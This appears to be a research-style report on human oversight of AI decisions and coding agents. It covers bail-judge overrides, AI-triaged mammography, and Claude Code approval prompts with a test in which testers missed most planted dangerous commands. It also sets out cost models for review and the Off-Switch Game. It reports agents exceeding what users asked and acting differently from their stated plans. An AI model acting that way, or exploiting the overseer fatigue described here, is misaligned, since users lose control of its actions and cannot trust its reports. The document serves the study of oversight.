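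A simple way to keep a person's judgement independent of the AI's is to ask each separately and call in a second person only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this method with about 41,800 human judgements from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. In the simulation, it did 4.45 percentage points better than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

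People who saw the advice mostly kept their own opinion. They adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases, and rejected wrong advice in 80%. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who diagnosed first and then saw an AI's view similarly corrected only 35–47% of their wrong diagnoses. This is the opposite of automation bias. People may keep an answer they have already committed to, and rely on the machine when they don't yet have one.

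In the ten datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. The published averages imply roughly these results:

| Who settles the disagreement | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| First person, without advice | 13 |
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 18 |
| Second person, judging independently | 21 |
| The AI | 21 |

The second person therefore did better than the first person did with advice, but on average no better than the AI. An organisation using this method would pay for a second opinion in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task. The expense makes most sense when the second person is an expert. In one dataset of hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's opinion was little better than chance.

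### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

In laboratory tasks, people often see the same information as the AI and have little at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real overrides by 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used each defendant's age, record and charges to recommend release or detention before trial. The judges made the decision, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

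A lenient judge releases riskier people, so a simple count of later arrests would make leniency look like poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also estimated what detained defendants would have done if released, using the cases of judges who released almost everyone at a given level of risk. The court assigned judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants, and these cases showed roughly how defendants at that level of risk behave when released.

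The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The judges' reports contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. To see how judges used this information, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the first algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges made better decisions than the second algorithm predicted for them, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than predicted, so what they added was mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone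 on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

Arrests are an imperfect measure because they depend on policing as well as what defendants do, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. This is strong evidence that, for decisions with a single, measurable goal, most overrides can do harm even when experienced professionals make them.

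### Mammograms sorted by AI

A person can keep the last word even when a machine's output determines how much human attention each case gets. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

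The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but does not establish a decrease, so the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates the result.

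The reduction in workload is much clearer. Lund University reports that the radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. Given 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 or so might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm.

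MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can safely reduce human checking if it concentrates that checking on the riskiest cases. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed.

### When an override helps

For decisions with two options, the effect of overrides on accuracy is

gain over the machine = override rate × (share of overrides that are right − share that are wrong)

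Giving a person the last word improves decisions if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it, even if the machine is more accurate overall. Going by the averages from the ten datasets, people who had seen the AI's advice stuck to a different answer in about 24 of every 100 cases. They were right in about 10 of those and wrong in 14, so their overrides lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points compared with the AI alone.

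When a person is right and the machine is wrong, the most obvious reason is that the person has information the machine lacks. A nurse may know that a patient has just vomited up a tablet that the record lists as taken. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when contextual information came with the predictions. But the weaker bail judges also had such information and it made their decisions worse, so people also need to learn which facts matter.

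People need feedback to learn, but experiments rarely provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. Human–AI pairs tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone when they had feedback (0.12) and worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure differs reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may do little good until people can find out how often the explained answers are wrong. None of these experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results.

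Feedback at work is often late or one-sided. A radiologist may wait two years to hear about a missed cancer. A bail judge may hear that someone they released was arrested again, but never finds out that someone they detained was harmless. This one-sided feedback could help explain why some judges overreact to a single bad case.

It is also hard to know who should have the power to override. The better bail judges had about as much experience as the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were in the best tenth. Few employers have that much data on any one employee's decisions.

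## How well do people supervise AI agents?

A programmer who hands a task to an AI agent has to oversee a long chain of decisions, most of which the agent makes, whereas a bail judge makes one decision per case. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software development, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers and their tools keep detailed logs.

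### What the overseer sees and is asked

The best-documented AI agent is Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each request led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The user can follow the commands on the screen and inspect the changed code afterwards.

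Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. The user had to judge a single step, often one line of technical text, and remember how it fitted into the task. With plan approval, the user instead accepts or corrects the agent's description of what it intends to do before it does the work. Users can compare a plan with what they want, which they know better than the agent does. But a plan doesn't list every command, and the agent may depart from it.

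A user who supervises an agent by watching and interrupting has only a veto. They can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but not a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. An agent that shows an approval prompt waits for an answer, as the linked infusion pump does, but the prompt offers no protection if the user approves without reading it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee agents. The developers put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the agent started, and into reviewing the code after it finished. They rarely watched the agent work. Several also treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although developers in the same interviews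 described agents whose actions didn't match what they said.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its approval prompts and reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures in August, when it announced that an automatic check would replace most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

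People who approve 97% of commands may still be checking them, since a perfect overseer would approve 97% if that many were harmless. The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems. People often reject a plan just because they want the task done another way, but they usually reject a command because something is wrong. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they probably have opinions on most plans but few commands.

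Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Developers report the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the true figures may be worse.

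### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice danger. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check is an AI model that compares each command with what the user asked for and blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

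Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, some of it may arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure to catch them.

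The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They had no data to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real damage. A developer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them (though not on what), which normally makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, and it could be too high or too low. It is still good evidence that a prompt alone does not make people read the commands.

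Anthropic's figures also make it possible to work out what the person added to the check:

| | Check blocked the command | Check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 of 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer because, as with doctors and diagnostic models, the cases that were hard for one were often hard for the other.

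This calculation assumes that testers would behave the same way with the check in place. They might do worse, since the check would remove most of the dangerous commands, which were already rare. They might also do better if the check removed most of the harmless prompts, leaving them only a few to read.

### What a careful reviewer could still add

A careful person may still have something to contribute, despite the testers' low score. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, describes a test of the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) may not mean that the agent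 can overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, and that knowledge makes an override worthwhile.

Some of the 52 cases were in the set only because an employee had refused the action at a prompt, so people do sometimes catch such actions in real work. Anthropic wrote that the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and that someone who already reviews every action carefully would arguably be worse off switching to it. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

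The company also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, partly because users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. A model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, the percentages will differ even when the danger is the same.

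In August, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users of these products now see far fewer prompts. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Why other experiments find better supervision

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the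 task required.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills were each given six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was right, in two it visibly failed, and in two it contained a hidden fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The experimenters had warned everyone that the tests covered only the basics. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

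| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in finished code | Two in six tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approving each action | An action beyond the request | Seven in 18 actions | 59.6% |

The low-prevalence effect predicts this order, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, while a coding agent's prompt may show only a technical command. Yan's sessions also ended after 18 actions, before people had much time to tire. Yan may also have counted some deliberate choices as failures. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

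The laboratory study gives a more direct sign that recent experience matters. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but the result suggests that a visible failure keeps people alert for a very short time. Skill also helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

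Yan also tested whether people could make their decisions in advance. One group set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test that. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

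### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic published a study of Claude Code use in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports its main figures. New users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.)

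Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be using their attention better, since they no longer review hundreds of requests to approve harmless actions.

The same explanation undermines the idea that experienced users are more vigilant. A beginner can refuse a command at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people objected less often overall. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

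Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect the product's default settings. According to the study passage in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Users who wanted it to act more independently had to change the settings, and they may have done so as they got to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users, who may have been more trusting from the start.

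Developers who give AI agents more autonomy may also scrutinize them less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve the remaining permission prompts without a close look. They were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could reach. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they cannot show whether a closer look would have caught anything.

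Records of real work show that developers supervise agents mainly by looking at what the agents have produced. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, but in another 45.7% they pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. The exact share is uncertain because an AI model classified the messages, but it is about ten times the rate of interruptions.

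Checking the result works well for code, because a developer can throw out a bad change before anyone uses it, but it comes too late to prevent a deleted database or a published password. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, more cited the agent misunderstanding the task (about 65%) than the agent being about to run a risky command (34%).

Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed is therefore probably better than approving each action for keeping the agent on task, but worse for preventing fast, irreversible mistakes. How much worse depends on how many of those mistakes the approval prompts would have stopped. If real users read the prompts as little as Anthropic's testers did, they lose little by switching them off. Settling the question would require measuring what share of harmful actions each kind of user stops, which neither the approval rate nor the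 interruption rate measures.

People's stated preferences fit this division. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. They were happy to let it search files or plan a schedule. They most wanted it to ask first (4.65 on a scale of 1 to 5) when it was about to email a professor, an act they could not undo and someone else would see. Some were unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. But people who want to be asked don't always answer well. Yan's participants chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreach.

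### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agents make the problem worse. In their account, users have to supervise an agent while doing their own job, and they face more commands, plans and reasoning than anyone can follow, so they start approving out of habit. Over months their skill and knowledge also fade, as Bainbridge said of plant operators. If developers train or evaluate agents on these users' approvals, they may reward whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and make later versions even harder to supervise.

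The claim about fatigue has the most support. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they went through more prompts, and a third of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful. Supervision is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. But even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the misses. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely.

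There is much less evidence about lasting harm. None of these studies tested the same people's judgement before and after months of using agents. In the laboratory study, people with more experience of agents were no worse at finding hidden faults than people with less, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The rise in interruptions among Anthropic's experienced users also doesn't fit a simple story of people becoming passive. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research in other fields, including medicine, where the evidence for lasting loss of skill is mixed. They also cite the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

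One result suggests that decline is not inevitable. Halfway through the laboratory study, the experimenters showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but overseers can get better during a session, at least when they find out what they missed. Users of coding agents often don't find out, or find out weeks later from a fault in the finished product.

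The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". But approvals could be a very misleading training signal. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so a company that treated every approval as proof of a good action would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands as good. The experiment does not show whether any company trains agents on approvals this way without other checks.

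Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. People have adapted, but largely by switching the prompts off or answering them out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping people engaged through measures such as breaks, deliberate friction and planted errors, and they favour automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. Anthropic's check goes further, because it takes over some of the judgement about what the user meant. That probably prevents more harm today than the prompts did, but users get less practice at recognising dangerous commands, which they need to do when the check misses one.

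## How can the best division of work be calculated?

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Whether a person with that catch rate is worth having depends on how common such commands are, how much harm they do and what the person's time costs. Researchers have worked out when a check is worth making (engineering), which cases to leave to a machine (economics) and how much a veto is worth (computer science).

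### When a check pays for itself

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It needs the probability of a failure, how often each of them misses failures or raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If right decisions cost nothing, the comparison comes down to

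expected cost per case = p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × W

where p is the probability that something is wrong, m the share of failures missed, H the harm from a missed failure, f the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, and W the cost of acting on a false alarm. The designer works this out for the person and for the machine and picks the lower figure.

Sometimes the calculation strongly favours relying on the automation. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a factory where an alert indicates to the control room operator that a milk container is empty. The operator can start cleaning it or inspect it first. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 0.15 shekels for obeying the alert and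 nearly 750 for inspecting. Obeying is the best choice even when the operator suspects a false alert, so the operator's judgement does not improve the decision.

More often, the designer has already chosen a machine and wants to know whether to add a person who checks it. Without the check, the expected cost per case is p × H. With it, the organisation pays c for each check, the person catches a share d of the errors (so d = 1 − m), and some wrong overrides creep in. The cost becomes c + p × (1 − d) × H + (1 − p) × f × W. The check pays when this is less than p × H, which simplifies to

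p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × W

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is what it costs in time and wrong overrides.

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and would each do $5,000 of harm. Each check costs 50 cents of someone's time, and the checker never blocks a harmless action. The detection rates below are those of Anthropic's testers.

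| Person checking | Share caught | Harm prevented | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | $8,500 | $5,000 |
| Average over all sessions | 13.6% | $6,800 | $5,000 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2,500 | $5,000 |

The check breaks even at a detection rate of 10%, so fatigue alone is enough to make a worthwhile check lose money. False alarms could also make it lose money. If the average tester refused 3% of the harmless actions, and each refusal wasted $5 of work, that would add about $1,500 to the cost and use up most of the gain.

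The stakes matter even more. If each dangerous action did $100,000 of harm, even the tired tester would prevent $50,000 of it for the same $5,000. The rule can therefore show whether approval prompts are worthwhile for actions with a given level of danger, but not whether they are worthwhile in general.

An automatic check changes the calculation. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which in this example would leave about $5,500 of expected harm. A person who still read every prompt would have to catch 91% of the dangerous commands the check missed to prevent $5,000 of that harm. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of such commands, which here would prevent $285 of harm.

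### Spreading limited attention

Few organisations have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. If the machine gives a reliable probability that each answer is right, the same reasoning works case by case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies it to software that reads figures from financial documents. Accepting a figure has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L, where q is the probability that it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Reviewing it costs c + r × L, where r is the probability that it is still wrong afterwards. Review is therefore better when

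q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs $1 and leaves an error in 0.5% of cases. If a wrong figure costs $100, a person should review any figure the software rates as less than 98.5% likely to be correct. For a $10 error, the threshold drops to 89.5%, and for a $1 error, no review is worthwhile. A company that sets one confidence threshold for every field will review some fields too often and others too rarely.

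Reviewers may not have time for every case that qualifies. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when only a fixed number of cases can be reviewed, it is best to choose those with the largest expected saving. Each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before. The Swedish mammography trial similarly reserved the second radiologist for the images with the highest risk scores.

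The calculation should also count the work that each review delays. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an office where drafts wait for a reviewer. In this model, the reviewer should skip drafts below a certain risk. Above that threshold, checking time should rise with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes. The threshold rises as the reviewer's time gets scarcer.

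A quick check can provide more than its proportional share of a full check's benefit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, which made the error rate easy to control. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered a whole draft, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. By the same calculation, a single lookup becomes worthwhile when 1.6% of drafts contain an error, and it remains the best choice until the rate reaches about 5.9%. One lookup did this well because the reviewer chose suspicious lines, finding the error about twice as often as a random lookup would. However, there were only 25 faulty drafts at each setting, and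 people may be worse at guessing where to look.

These rules treat each case separately, but an agent's mistakes can build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a model in which the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews:

cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions left unreviewed, h the expected harm from one such action if errors do not spread, and β how strongly they spread. If β is zero, the best policy is all or nothing. If β is positive and h is less than c, the cost is lowest at

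a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

or at full autonomy if this comes to more than 1. In the paper's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should have 78% of its actions left alone. At 80% of the review cost, the figure falls to 8%, and above 100% someone should review everything.

The paper offers this as a conceptual model, and its numbers aren't based on data. It also assumes that review prevents all the harm, but the value of reviewing everything risky depends on how much the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents only that share of the harm, so even if errors don't spread, expected harm would have to be more than seven times the review cost for review to be worthwhile.

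### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

A person's detection rate also depends on what the machine shows them. Someone who sees that an AI's confidence is 95% may stop looking, or may ignore the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure the combined effect of such reactions so that they don't have to model them.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a statement is true. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that it is true, adjusted so that 70% of the statements rated 0.7 really are true. V(x) is the probability that a person gives the right answer after seeing x. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. The designer should therefore automate the cases where

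max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and leave the rest to people. V(x) already includes the effects of people's knowledge, effort and distrust, so nobody has to measure these separately.

Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly could never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its estimate. Apart from saving people's time, automation therefore helps in this model only because people use the AI's estimate badly.

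In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people on an online work site judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. The similar totals concealed large differences between cases:

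| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the estimate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

The researchers used these results to predict how well five ways of dividing the work would do, and tested the predictions on new participants that September.

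| Division of work | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
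| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Predicting results for new people and new arrangements is a demanding test, but no prediction was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them.

The best division beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimate in the cases left to them made no detectable difference to accuracy. Without the estimate, people spent about 16 seconds per statement instead of 20 (averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided), mainly because that version left fewer statements to them. An employer might reasonably prefer that version to save on wages.

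Participants erred mostly by trusting themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, however, distrust of the AI was the main problem. A hospital therefore has to measure its own V(x) instead of using one from a fact-checking experiment.

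The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what happens with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. It combines the new model's estimates with the V(x) measured in 2024, using a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
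| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from involving people shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4. With GPT-4o, people had to judge about 20 statements for each extra right answer, and with GPT-5.6 Sol they would have to judge about 35. Participants took about 47 seconds per statement, so judging 35 would take nearly half an hour.

No new participants took part, so this estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A more important limit is that the participants were amateurs checking public facts, so they knew little that the AI could not find out. Where people have information that the AI lacks, V(x) could stay above the AI's accuracy even when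 the AI is confident.

### What a veto is worth

Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight, but a veto is most useful when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with zero for doing nothing.

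If the robot acts at once, the expected result is the average of U. If it waits, a person who always chooses correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to show how a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch working, but a designer can use the same calculation to find the value of keeping a veto.

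Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Without a check, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. With a perfect overseer, the bad outcome never happens and the value rises to 9. If the overseer makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, the value is

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. An overseer who decides by coin toss lowers the value to 2, which is worse than having no overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving.

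A single error rate can mislead, because real overseers often err mostly in one direction. With separate rates for catching bad actions (d) and blocking good ones (f), the value in this example is

4 + 5d − 9f

This agrees with the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, assuming that checking takes no time or effort. An overseer who catches only 13.6% of bad actions still adds 0.68 to the value if they never block a good one. They do harm only if they block more than about 7.6% of good actions. An overseer who approves everything adds nothing and wastes only their own time, although other people may wrongly believe that the actions were properly checked.

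Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs less when more is at stake. The chance that this person allows the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/k))

where exp is the exponential function and a larger k means more erratic choices. With k = 10, the person would wrongly block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −50 one less than 1% of the time, and the veto would raise the value from 4 to about 6.5. That seems too hopeful for approval prompts, because someone who approves without reading does not become more careful as the danger grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

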